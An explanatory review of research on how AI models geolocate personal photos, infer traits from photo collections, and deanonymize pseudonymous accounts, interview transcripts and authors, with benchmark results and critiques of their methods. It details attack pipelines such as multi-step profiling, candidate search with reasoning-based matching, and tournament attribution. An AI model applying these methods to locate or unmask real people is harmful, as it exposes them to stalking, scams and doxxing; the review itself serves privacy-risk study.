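### What a distance score measures

For each photo, researchers calculate the shortest distance over the Earth's surface between the model's guess and the true location. The score at 1 km is the fraction of test photos for which this distance is 1 km or less. Researchers call it recall@1km or accuracy@1km, and most papers report it at several distances.

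Narrowing a photo's location from all the land on Earth to a circle with a radius of 25 km takes 16.2 bits of information. Narrowing it to a radius of 1 km takes 25.5 bits, because that circle has 1/625 of the area. The two levels of precision help different attackers. A guess within 25 km usually gives the city. A scammer can use that to make a message sound local, a burglar can use it to learn that someone is abroad, and it can be combined with other clues to identify a person. A guess within 1 km gives a stalker the right neighbourhood. In a district with 5,000 people per square kilometre, that circle still contains about 16,000 people, but the stalker can walk around it, or browse its streets online, looking for the front door in the photo.

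A model can be good at estimating the general area where a photo was taken but poor at finding the exact location. On Wang and colleagues' Korean pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro's guesses were within 100 km of the true location for 67% of them, within 20 km for 42%, within 1 km for 16% and within 100 metres for 3.5%. Papers use the same label for different distances, which makes their results harder to compare. "City level" means 10 km in *VeilLens* (2026), a study of how to protect photos, 20 km in Wang and colleagues' paper, and 25 km in other studies.

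### DoxBench: photos of people and their homes

Most older tests used landmarks, tourist photos or street views. Luo and colleagues wanted pictures more like those that could put someone at risk, so for DoxBench they took 500 photos themselves, with iPhones, in and around six Californian cities. Level 1 shows a recognisable person in a public place, level 2 shows a home or its immediate surroundings with nobody in the picture, and level 3 shows both a recognisable person and a home or its surroundings. The researchers also separated selfies from other portraits and added a "mirror" class, in which the location is visible mainly in a reflection, for six categories in all. They based the mirror class on the case of a Japanese singer whose stalker worked out an address from the reflection in the singer's eyes.

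The researchers asked 13 models where each picture was taken and gave the same task to 268 people recruited online who had little experience of geolocation. They counted a guess as precise if it fell within 564 metres (1,850 feet), the radius within which Californian privacy law treats location data as sensitive. The table shows some of the results for a single guess.

| Who guessed | Gave a usable answer | Within 564 m, of all photos | Median error when answering |
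| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-expert people | 99% | 6.0% | 37.2 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 19.7% | 4.6 km |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 17.4% | 4.4 km |
| o3 | 81% | 14.7% | 5.5 km |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 7.5% | 30.9 km |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 6.0% | 0.4 km |

The strongest models were about three times as likely as the non-experts to make a precise guess. Luo and colleagues also say that most of the models beat the people, which depends on the measure. Eight of the 13 made more precise guesses, one of them (GPT-4o) by a hair. On the paper's own combined score, only four did better with one guess. That score, GLARE, estimates how many bits of location information a model gives away. In simplified form:

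GLARE = H + v × log2(A / (π × median error × mean error))

Here v is the share of photos for which the model gives an answer, A is the Earth's land area, and H is a small term, at most 1 bit, for the information in whether the model answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.0 bits and the people scored 13.1. The paper reports these scores multiplied by 100. Models that often gave no address, including all the Claude models, scored low.

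A low score of that kind reflects reluctance to answer as well as inability. GPT-4o seems to have answered mainly when the location was easy, which explains its tiny median error. When the researchers told it to reason through the clues first, it gave an answer for 74% of the photos it had previously left unanswered. The reported errors are also somewhat too low, because the researchers removed outliers before calculating them.

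The photos that would help a stalker most were the hardest for the models to locate. For models that reason before answering, the share of precise guesses fell by 11.1 percentage points from level 1 to level 2, and by another 2.8 points at level 3. The share was only 3.5% in the mirror class, although o3 recognised two Los Angeles towers reflected in the sensor of a self-driving car.

DoxBench used unpublished photos, so the models could not have memorised them. But the researchers staged many of the scenes and deliberately included clues such as house numbers and number plates. They took no pictures inside private homes, for legal and ethical reasons, and worked almost entirely in one wealthy, heavily photographed state. The comparison group was made up of paid crowd workers, who may not try as hard as someone with a grudge.

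### The kind of photo matters more than the model

Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models on four existing datasets. GPT-4.1 did best overall. Its guesses were within 1 km for 61% of the pictures in GPTGeoChat, a collection designed to resemble social media posts, and for 19.1% of those in Im2GPS3k, a set of about 3,000 photos from Flickr. On 500 street-level images from around the world, its guesses were within 100 km for only 11.6%.

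The 61% that people quote needs to be read with care for two reasons. First, about 85% of the GPTGeoChat pictures contain text, so many may show the name of the place or of a business there. People do post pictures of restaurant fronts and station signs, though, so a test without any text would be unrealistically hard. Second, the collection has 1,000 pictures, but the researchers report only whole-percentage scores on it for all 25 models. That would be very unlikely with 1,000 pictures and suggests that they used about 100, in which case the true figure could be 10 points higher or lower.

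Wang and colleagues measured what happens when the text is in a caption. Their benchmark, KoreaGEO, has 1,080 Street View pictures from South Korea, spread evenly over nine types of place and four types of area, from Seoul to rural counties. They had o3 write two captions for each picture in the style of a social media post. One kind expressed a mood and avoided place names, and the other named the place. Ten models then guessed from the picture alone, and from the picture with each caption. These are the percentages within 1 km for three of them:

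| Model | Picture only | With a vague caption | With a caption naming the place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9 | 16.6 | 56.5 |
| o3 | 9.9 | 13.9 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 5.8 | 46.2 |

The big gain comes mostly from reading the caption. If it names the café, the model can find the location without analyzing the photo. Vague captions are the more interesting test because the model has to combine two weak sources. With them, Gemini and o3 improved a little, but six of the ten models got worse at 1 km. Wang and colleagues suspect that phrases such as "a convenience store near a subway" led those models to focus on irrelevant details.

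KoreaGEO also found that accuracy varied widely within one country. On average, the ten models placed 37% of urban scenes and 14% of rural ones within 20 km of the true location. Landmarks and tourist sites were the easiest to locate to the street, and residential areas were among the hardest. When unsure, models tended to answer Seoul. The guesses of Alibaba's Qwen2 were about as concentrated as if it had spread them evenly over four cities, compared with 33 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some smaller models beat larger ones on pictures of Seoul because they guessed Seoul too often.

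Qian and colleagues found an even larger gap between regions. The street-level half of their benchmark, EarthWhere, consists of 310 pictures from online videos in which people explain how they located a photo. Of these, 122 came from YouTube and mainly show Europe and America, while 188 came from the Chinese site Bilibili and mainly show China. Answers in words earned credit for each correct level, from country down to street, until the first mistake. Without search, the average score was 61% on the YouTube pictures and 18% on those from Bilibili.

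The researchers attribute this to regional bias in the models. That is probably part of the reason, but the two groups of pictures come from different video makers and may differ in difficulty, perhaps because YouTube presenters prefer easier puzzles. The videos also reveal the answers. A model may have been trained on a transcript, and with web search it could in principle find the video. Someone also chose each of these pictures because a skilled person could solve it, which isn't true of a typical holiday photo.

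*Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, reposted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes two trials that the investigative outlet Bellingcat ran in the summer of 2025. In the first, Bellingcat gave 25 of its staff's own holiday photos, from every continent, to a range of models and to Google Lens, the image-search tool that investigators already relied on. It graded each answer from 0 to 10. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored highest, but Google Lens beat most of the other models. Most of the academic tests lack this comparison with an existing tool, so it is hard to say how much the models add.

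Two months later, Bellingcat dropped five photos that it had since published and repeated the trial with 24 systems. Google's AI Mode, which combines a version of Gemini 2.5 with Google's search engine, came first. It was the only system to identify the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. The Ferris wheel there had misled several older models into naming another Dutch resort. The new GPT-5 did worse than o4-mini-high and placed the same beach in France. With 20 photos, one or two lucky answers can change the ranking, so the trials are better evidence that results vary between versions than that any one system is best.

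### Newer models, and a flaw in the benchmarks

The models discussed so far all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. In *Where or Who?*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two models from 2026. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash located 24.3% of 4,536 Flickr photos to within 1 km, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol located 17.2%. On 5,000 street-level images, Gemini named the right country for 66.4% and GPT for 57.9%. These scores aren't much higher than those of older models on similar photos, but they are weak evidence about the pace of progress because the test sets differ and Flash is Google's line of lighter models.

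Specialised geolocation systems learn from, or search through, large collections of photos with known locations. Jiang and colleagues' main finding was about the benchmarks, where 75% of the Flickr test photos and 98% of the street-level ones came from photographers who also had pictures in those collections. A system could therefore do well by recognising someone's camera and habits instead of the place. To measure the effect, the researchers compared removing the test photographers' pictures from the collections with removing an equal number of random pictures.

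On the street-level images, removing random pictures made almost no difference, but removing the photographers' pictures cut the country accuracy of PLONK, previously the best system, from about 73% to 47%. On the Flickr photos, the share that the leading specialised system placed within 1 km fell from 25% to 12%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol, which use no such collection of pictures, moved up to first and second place on both tests. Earlier rankings had therefore understated the danger of general-purpose models relative to specialised tools that few people know how to run.

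If someone posts anonymous pictures on one account and pictures with locations on another, a system that recognises their camera and habits may help an attacker link the two. Jiang and colleagues found that search systems favoured pictures by the same photographer over equally similar pictures by others, but they did not test whether this could link accounts.

The makers of general-purpose models may have trained them on the public photos in these benchmarks. To check, Wang and colleagues took 270 new photos in Seoul. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 23.7% of the new photos within 1 km, against 28.5% of Street View pictures of the city, while o3 did better on the new photos (28.2% against 23.3%). Within 100 metres, most models did better on the new photos, perhaps because those photos were sharper. Memorised pictures therefore can't explain most of the ability, at least in Seoul. A model will still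 locate a famous square far more reliably than a suburban cul-de-sac, because the internet contains thousands of other people's photos of the square.

The next table collects scores at 1 km from several of these tests.

| Photos | Source | Model | Within 1 km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like social media posts, most with text | Grainge and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 61% |
| Flickr (Im2GPS3k) | Grainge and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 19% |
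| Flickr (YFCC4k) | Jiang and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% |
| Korean street views | Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% |
| YouTube puzzles | Qian and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 66% |
| Bilibili puzzles | Qian and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 6% |

The same model scores from 6% to 66%, depending on the pictures. The 6% is 3 of the 47 Bilibili pictures. A single figure for how well AI can locate photos means little without a description of the photos, and none of these sets is a random sample of what people post.

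### From the place to the person

A picture of a room can reveal things about its owner even if nobody is in it. In an example from Tömekçe and colleagues, a student bedroom has a Green Bay Packers logo on the wall, and GPT-4V infers that the occupant probably lives in Wisconsin. To test this more widely, they collected pictures from Reddit forums where people post their rooms and belongings, looking mainly for pictures without people. Human labellers, who could search the web, recorded what each picture suggested about its owner's age, sex, location, income and other attributes. The researchers then dropped any label that the owner's comments contradicted.

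The best of seven models matched 77.6% of the 554 remaining labels. That is lower than GPT-4's 85.5% on written posts, though the two sets of labels are too different for a strict comparison. The models were about 480 times faster and 117 times cheaper than the labellers.

As with the written posts, the labels record what a person could infer from the same material. The comments are only a partial check. Many people never mention their income on Reddit, so their comments would not correct a wrong income label. Sex is the largest category, with 128 labels, and most of its pictures show no people. Labellers and models must have relied largely on stereotypes about men's and women's rooms, so here too they could share the same mistakes.

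*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) compared guesses from text alone with guesses from text and images, using synthetic social media profiles. Images helped most with sex and appearance, but they made little difference for a few attributes or lowered the score. Income remained among the hardest attributes to infer, as it was for GPT-4 on written posts.

### What many photos reveal together

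One photo of a hospital corridor might come from a visit to a friend, but several taken in different months suggest that the person is a patient or a nurse. A photo of a work badge or a night bus might then show which. To measure how well models combine photos in this way, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations for *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*. Each volunteer supplied ten photos and answered questions about themselves. The resulting dataset, PAPI, covers 12 attributes: age, sex, region, hygiene, daily routine, general health, spending, income, occupation, personality type, sociability and leadership.

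Because the volunteers supplied the answers, a model can't score well just by agreeing with a labeller, which is a real improvement on the Reddit pictures. Liu and colleagues' system, HolmesEye, works through the photos in five steps:

1. A vision-language model describes each photo separately.
2. It looks at the photos in groups of three and describes links between them, such as recurring objects or a shared style.
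3. A language model combines the notes into a first profile and lists what is still missing.
4. The vision-language model goes back to the photos to answer questions about the gaps.
5. The language model settles on a final profile.

With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, HolmesEye scored 90.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 79.7 for the best single prompt with the same model. Fifty educated people did the task by hand for 50 of the profiles and averaged 75.5. They took 11.5 minutes per profile, while HolmesEye took less than 3.5.

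Two of the experiments are relevant to how much combining clues helps. In the simpler one, the researchers varied the number of photos for 50 of the volunteers. With a single prompt, Claude's score rose from 62.2 with five photos to 72.5 with seven and 79.7 with ten, then barely changed with an eleventh. Much of that rise may not come from combining clues, because ten photos are more likely than five to include one that reveals the answer by itself. The researchers attribute the low scores to missing information.

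The other experiment removed the step that compares photos with one another. The average score fell from 90.5 to 84.9, but removing any of the other steps lowered it nearly as much, so the average does little to distinguish this step from the others. The score for occupation fell from 94.3 to 79.6, a much larger drop than removing any other step caused. The score for spending fell by 8 points and the score for age by only 3. This pattern makes sense because one picture of a face shows roughly how old someone is, while a uniform or a desk could come from a single unusual day unless it appears in several photos.

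The scoring is more lenient than it looks, because HolmesEye could earn partial credit for a near miss on every attribute except sex. Suppose an attribute has five levels, with people spread evenly across them, and an answer loses a quarter of a point for each level it is off. Someone who always chose the middle level would score 70 without looking at any photos. Liu and colleagues report no such baseline, so nobody can tell how much of the 90.5 reflects knowledge of the individual. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also graded the answers for age, region, occupation and personality, including those it had helped produce.

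This matters most for the claims about personality and health. The personality label is a Myers-Briggs type, a four-letter code from a popular questionnaire that many psychologists distrust. HolmesEye scored 70.2 on it, its lowest result, and a random code shares two of its four letters with the true one on average. The health labels cover hygiene, daily routine and general condition, so PAPI doesn't test whether a model could spot diabetes or depression in someone's photo album, though such conditions are closer to what most people would want to hide. In the tests, Claude and GPT-4o also tended to place people in higher social and economic classes than they belonged to.

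Liu and colleagues asked volunteers to choose ten pictures that hinted at their attributes, and some volunteers supplied similar pictures from public sources instead of their own, so the photos are not a fair sample of an album. Ten random photos from a phone would probably reveal less. But an app with access to the whole phone could read thousands of photos, along with their dates, and none of these studies has tested a collection of that size.

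## Experiments that hide a known identity and ask for it back

Inferring someone's city or job is only part of re-identification. To test whether a system can also name the person, researchers need to know the right name, and they don't know it for people who are truly anonymous. If a system attributes an account to a certain dentist in Leeds, only the dentist can confirm or deny it. Checking such guesses could also expose people who chose to stay hidden.

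Researchers have two ways around this. They can take people who openly link two of their own accounts, remove the link and any names, and see whether the system can restore the link. Or they can split one person's posts in two, treat the halves as separate accounts, and ask the system to match them. Lermen and colleagues used both designs in a February 2026 study.

Both designs probably make the task too easy. People who put their LinkedIn address in a forum bio aren't hiding, so they have little reason to be careful about what else they reveal. The two halves of a split account share the owner's habits and favourite topics, but someone with a secret second account may use it for things they never mention on the first.

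### An agent on the open web

Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose public bios linked to a LinkedIn profile. A model summarised what each user had written and removed the direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user from the summary. It named 226 of them correctly, at 90% precision. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so each correct name cost between $1.50 and $6. The researchers say the same work could take a human investigator hours, but they report no timed comparison.

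The result depends heavily on what Lermen and colleagues removed from the profiles. They deleted anything that leads straight to the user when typed into a search engine, such as a personal website, a username or a code repository, and replaced the names of projects the user had founded with general descriptions. They kept universities, the names of colleagues, local businesses, hobbies and programming tools, because searching for any one of these does not lead to the user. A person trying to stay anonymous might well leave out several of these details. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

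Two smaller tests on Reddit gave lower recall. Of 25 academics whose usernames contained their real names, the agent identified 13 correctly and 5 wrongly after the names were removed. Of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn address to get advice on a CV, it identified 9 correctly and 1 wrongly. Many in the CV group had written only about general software topics, without mentioning an employer or a project. Everyone in both groups had identified themselves at some point. Recall is presumably lower still for people who have never done so, but this design can't measure it.

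### Four stages in place of one agent

The agent is hard to study because nobody outside the search company knows how much its search engine contributes to the results. It also produces only one combination of precision and recall, while an attacker might want a more or less cautious system. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that looks for matches in a fixed candidate pool. They gave it 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, with names and links removed, and asked which account belonged to each profile. A stalker or employer who knows someone's name and wants to find their pseudonymous account faces this task.

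The system works in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model reads everything an account has posted and writes a short biographical profile.
2. **Search.** An embedding model converts each profile into a list of numbers, so that similar profiles get similar numbers. The system keeps the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. **Reason.** A cheap model picks the likeliest of the 100, or none. If it picks one, a stronger model (GPT-5.2) compares that account with the LinkedIn profile in detail.
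4. **Calibrate.** The stronger model states how confident it is, and the system abstains below a threshold that the attacker chooses.

For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix attack to professional facts. Their version records which of 332 attributes each user has, such as a programming language, an employer or a city. Two users score highly if they share many attributes, and rare attributes count for more. The table gives recall at three levels of precision.

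| Method | 90% precision | 98% precision | 99% precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical (Netflix-style) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

Search works well for producing a shortlist but poorly for judging whether the top candidate is right. Reasoning therefore doubles recall at 90% precision and multiplies it by ten at 99%. Letting the model think for longer helps only an attacker who wants to be nearly certain. The 45.1% figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers report 33.0% for what seems to be the same setting in a passage about pool size.

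The classical method's 0.1% is one person out of 987. It actually ranked the right account first for 5.1% of them, but its scores didn't separate these successes from its many errors. This doesn't mean that the old method is useless. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reran it on the original Netflix ratings, with pools of 1,000 subscribers and some noise in the ratings and dates. When the attacker knew eight ratings, it found the right subscriber 98.8% of the time, and an agent running GPT-5 managed 99.0%. With only two ratings, GPT-5 was clearly ahead, at 79.2% against 60.2%, while an agent running Claude 4.5 scored 53.3%. (Ko and colleagues' abstract compares the 79.2% with 56.0%, but that is for a version that tolerates date errors of 14 days, and their dates were off by up to 21.)

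So the old method works on the kind of table it was designed for and fails on unstructured prose. Lermen and colleagues didn't compare their system with a program that matches prose without a language model, such as one that compares writing style. Some of the gap between 0.1% and 45.1% may come from using the whole text instead of 332 attributes, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

They also measured how recall falls as the pool grows. At 90% precision, the full system found 68.3% of people in a pool of 1,000, 63.2% in a pool of 10,000 and 55.2% in the pool of 89,000. A straight line fits these and the smaller pools fairly well:

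recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log10(number of candidates)

Recall falls by about 9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of candidates. Extending this trend gives 45% recall with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. The estimate for a million is a fairly modest extrapolation, since that is only 11 times the largest pool tested, but the estimate for 100 million is little more than a guess. The reasoning stage receives only 100 candidates, and as the pool grows, the right account will more often be missing from that list. An attacker could lengthen the list, but that would cost more.

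### One history split in two

Few people link their accounts in public, so tests that rely on such links are small. Splitting each person's posting history in two gives researchers thousands of test cases, since any active user will do. In Lermen and colleagues' film test, the first half was what a person had posted in Reddit's main film forum during 2024, and the second was what they had posted in five more specialised forums, such as one for horror. A model turned the posts into short reviews with a title, an estimated rating and a date. For each of 9,781 people, the system then had to match the two halves using only opinions about films.

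Overall recall was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. It depended strongly on how many films the person had discussed in both halves:

| Films discussed in both halves | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

The 241 people in the bottom row are 2.5% of the total but account for about 14% of the correct matches at 90% precision. This is what we would expect if each shared film adds a weak clue. But people who discuss ten of the same films in two places probably also write more about each one, so the number of films may not fully explain the result. The researchers also left out everyone whose halves had no film in common, so recall across all users of these forums would be lower.

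The other test split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users by time, discarding a year from the middle of each so that the two halves wouldn't discuss the same news. The candidate pool contained the later halves of these histories and of 5,000 other users' histories. The system summarised each half as a list of traits, in the style of "paediatric nurse, keeps pythons, plays the mandolin", and chose among the 15 closest candidates.

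For calibration, the system ran a tournament among its proposed matches. A small model compared two at a time and picked the more plausible one, and after 15 rounds the system had ranked them all. Recall at 99% precision was 0.2% for the classical method (which used only the list of forums each person posted in), 16.0% with search, 20.3% with selection by a model, and 38.4% with the tournament. At 90% precision, the full system's recall was 67.3%.

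Ranking therefore improved the results more than selection did here, whereas reasoning accounted for most of the improvement in the LinkedIn test. The tournament made the results worse on the film data, perhaps because the small model's pairwise judgments were less reliable than the GPT-5.2 confidence scores they replaced. The tournament also needs a large batch of targets to compare with one another, so it is useful for unmasking a whole forum but not for someone with only one target.

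The time test favours the attacker. Everyone in it had been active for at least three years and had at least 100 comments in each half. In the first stage, the model was instructed to keep any comment posted in a forum that was revealing by itself, such as one for people with diabetes or residents of Portland. Someone who keeps posting to both forums under the same username is easy to match with their earlier comments, but a person who opens a new account to disappear might avoid one or both.

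Lermen and colleagues also extrapolate this test to a million candidates and predict about 35% recall at 90% precision. They base this prediction on three pool sizes, the largest with 10,000 candidates, and advise reading it with large margins of error.

### When most targets have no match

In all the results so far, every target had a match in the pool. A real attacker can't count on that. Most people on LinkedIn have no Hacker News account, and for each of them any guess is wrong. Let π be the share of targets that do have a match. Three error and success rates then determine precision:

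- T is recall, the share of matchable targets that the system matches correctly.
- M is the share of matchable targets for which it guesses wrongly.
- F is the share of unmatchable targets for which it makes any guess.

Out of all targets, a fraction πT get a correct guess, πM get a wrong guess although a right one existed, and (1 − π)F get a guess when there was nothing to find. This gives the formula:

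precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Suppose T is 0.45, M is 0.02 and F is 0.01 (these values are invented), and the attacker has 10,000 targets. If half of them have a match, the system makes 2,250 correct guesses, 100 wrong ones on targets with a match and 50 on those without one, so its precision is 94%. If only 1% have a match, the same system makes 45 correct guesses and 2 wrong ones on targets with a match, but 99 wrong ones on the 9,900 without one, so its precision falls to 31%.

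An attacker can respond by raising the confidence threshold, which lowers all three rates. Lermen and colleagues calculated how much recall would remain, using the time test and 5,000 extra targets with no match. They left out the tournament because it makes the targets' scores depend on one another. Recall at 90% precision fell as matches became rarer, but it levelled off at about 9% and stayed there even when only one target in 10,000 had a match.

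Recall levels off because the test was small. With matches that rare and recall at 9%, 90% precision allows about one wrong guess per million targets who have no match. The test had only 5,000 such targets, so a single wrong guess would have put the error rate at 200 times the limit. The system could stay within the limit only with a threshold so high that it made no guess on any of the 5,000. At that threshold it still matched about 9% of the people who had a match. Once the measured rate of wrong guesses on targets without a match, F, is zero, π cancels out of the formula, so the calculated precision no longer depends on how rare matches are.

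But a system that makes no errors among 5,000 people could still make many among millions. If the threshold sits just above the highest score that any of the 5,000 received, the next unmatchable person has, on average, about one chance in 5,000 of exceeding it. At that error rate, if 1,000 of 10 million targets had a match, the system would name about 90 correctly and about 2,000 wrongly, for a precision of 4%. Precision would stay at 90% only if at least one target in 50 had a match. The 9% is good evidence that some people's histories are distinctive enough to stand out from thousands of strangers, but weak evidence for the claim about one in 10,000, which the researchers present as a conjecture.

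The formula also shows that selection bias can inflate precision, even if the rate of false guesses is the same for ordinary users. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for ordinary users, but argue that the rate of false guesses should carry over, so any guess the system makes is likely to be right. But if recall on more careful people is 5% instead of 45%, while M and F stay at 0.02 and 0.01 and half the targets have a match, precision drops from 94% to 63%, because the wrong guesses remain and most of the right ones are gone. The attacker would need a higher threshold, and would need to know how careful their targets are to choose it.

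### Interviews with the names taken out

Some researchers have tried the attack on people whose identities they didn't know. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, conducted by an AI system called Anthropic Interviewer. The system began its 125 interviews with scientists by asking them to describe a recent research project from start to finish. Anthropic had redacted some details, but a description of an unusual project can still lead a reader to the published paper.

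Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 scientists whose transcripts seemed to discuss published work and had an agent search for the publication and rate its confidence in each candidate. Each transcript took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. The agent rated its confidence "very high" for seven, and Li accepted six after comparing transcripts and papers by hand. Lermen and colleagues later ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged 9 of those identifications correct.

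The 25% and 27% shares depend on which transcripts the researchers chose to attack in each study. Out of all 125 scientists, the shares are 5% and 7%. Ko and colleagues also confirmed six scientists using a different agent, but they can't tell whether these are the same six as Li's because neither study reveals names.

Nobody can fully verify these matches because, as Lermen and colleagues point out, the task has no ground truth. The count therefore depends on manual checking. The checker compares the transcript with the same publications that led the agent to its answer, and a colleague on a similar project might fit almost as well. Finding the paper also doesn't always identify the person. Some of Li's cases involved a thesis with a single author, but a paper with six authors leaves six candidates. Recall is unknown too, because nobody knows how many of the scientists an ideal investigator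 could have found. Still, Li's matches agreed on methods, results, timelines and team make-up, so most of them are probably correct.

Li told Anthropic within a day of the release. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li notes that the interview script for the general workforce had assured people that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

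Ko and colleagues had the same difficulty with search histories that AOL, an internet company, released without names in 2006. They chose 40 histories that mentioned many places, jobs and unusual interests, and used public records to confirm identities for 10 of them. They could check one case properly, because it came from ChatGPT conversations from their own group of at most 12 people. An agent that read 30 of these conversations, with names and email addresses masked, correctly named one member.

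### Known identities, and what models already remember

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed several rounds of checking. They then built a test in which they knew each person's identity, using 822 people who had invited questions about themselves on Reddit's "ask me anything" forum and linked to web pages about their work. GPT-5.4-mini wrote an interview for each person in the style of Anthropic's, using facts from those pages but only hinting at the most identifying ones, and reviewers removed names. People asked to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

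Agents then tried to name each person using up to ten web searches, with results from the forum itself blocked. The five best of 15 setups correctly named 47% to 48% of the people. An attacker could also use the models' confidence ratings to pick out the answers most likely to be right. For six of the setups, keeping only answers rated "high" or "very high" raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

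The 48% figure is surely too high for ordinary people. People who invite the public to question them tend to have something to publicise, and the interviews were written from web pages that the agents could then find. The 3.4% figure for the real transcripts may be too low, since it counts only the matches that remained after checking, but it gives some idea of the difference between the two settings.

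For people with some public presence, a good part of the attack works from what the model has memorised, without web search. When Wen and Li ran some of the models again without search, three of them still named between 15% and 28% of the people. One of the three was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Without search, it gave high-confidence answers for 12% of the interviews, down from 39%, but over 93% of those answers were still correct.

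This makes it harder to interpret the tests on Hacker News and Reddit, which Lermen and colleagues suspect are in most models' training data. They argue that memorisation can't be the whole explanation because the system does better when it reasons for longer. That is weak evidence, since longer reasoning might also help a model remember. The time test is more reassuring because the model that chose between candidates saw only lists of traits, so it couldn't recognise a comment by its wording. The open-web agent's results are more doubtful, because a model may have read a user's comments and bio during training.

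Knowing whether a model got a correct name from memory or from a search helps predict who is at risk, though the difference doesn't matter to an attacker. Reports from November 2026 of models naming a Reddit user from one comment suggest that memory is becoming a larger part of the problem for people with long public histories.

### Matching by how people write

Lermen and colleagues' system relies mostly on what people say about themselves. Peer reviews and news articles contain little of that, so an attacker has to identify the writer by style. Researchers have done this for decades with stylometry, the study of measurable writing habits such as sentence length and word choice, usually with a short list of suspects and plenty of text from each.

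Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, removed the need for a short list. They collected 147,367 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 2023 to 2025. Given one review, their system tries to find others by the same reviewer. An embedding search first narrows the pool to 2,000 reviews. The system shuffles these into groups of ten, and a model picks the two in each group that most resemble the target. The winners form new groups, and the process repeats until at most 20 remain. Because one unlucky grouping could eliminate a good candidate, the tournament runs five times with different groups, and reviews earn more points for surviving later rounds.

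Only the reviewers know what they wrote, so nine volunteers among them checked the results for 25 of their reviews. In 28% of cases at least one of the system's top five candidates was theirs, and in 44% at least one of the top 20 was. Random guessing would succeed 0.03% and 0.13% of the time, respectively. The system did far better than chance, but 28% is only 7 of 25 cases, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 14% to 48%.

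The result is also account linking rather than re-identification. A reviewer can be named only if one of the linked reviews reveals who wrote it, for example by pressing for citations to the reviewer's own papers. The match may also depend as much on subject as on style, because a specialist in protein folding will review several papers on the subject, and the embedding search favours texts on similar subjects.

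The tournament did better on blogs and emails. With 1,500 bloggers and ten posts from each, the top five candidates included another post by the same author 74% of the time, and the top 20 did 94% of the time. When the researchers removed the elimination rounds and scored all candidates once, the top-five rate fell to 40%.

In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found that identifying a journalist by writing style depended heavily on having a prepared set of candidates. They gave GPT-4.1 measurements of an article's style, such as average sentence length and the share of words used only once, and asked it to identify the journalist. When the agent had to find suspects by searching the web, its 20 candidates included the true author for only 1.2% of articles, and it never identified the right journalist. When it had a prepared database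 of journalists and their earlier articles, its candidates included the true author for 78.1% of articles. Its first choice was right for 7.8% of articles, and one of its top three was right for 15.6%.

The same system did much better at judging whether a particular suspect had written an article. With 500 earlier articles by that person, it reached an F1 score of 0.827. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Half the test articles were by the suspect, so a program that always answered yes would score 0.67. The result is therefore useful to an attacker but far from conclusive. Even before language models, an employer with three suspects for a leaked memo was in a better position than someone with no idea who wrote it.

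### Court decisions

The clearest negative result comes from Switzerland, where courts publish rulings with the names of the parties removed. Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, asked several models to name the person in each of 7,673 rulings from 2019, and the Federal Supreme Court, which knows the names, checked the plausible answers. Only two models, both small and trained on legal texts, identified anyone, and both named the same person. GPT-4 was tested on only 50 of the rulings and kept replying that the text didn't contain the name.

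The same models did well on Wikipedia biographies with the name masked. In 71% of these, at least one of GPT-4's five guesses shared a first name or surname with the right answer. This standard is lenient, but the result suggests that the models could do the task when their training data included text about the person. Few people in Swiss court cases are famous enough to be covered in that data.

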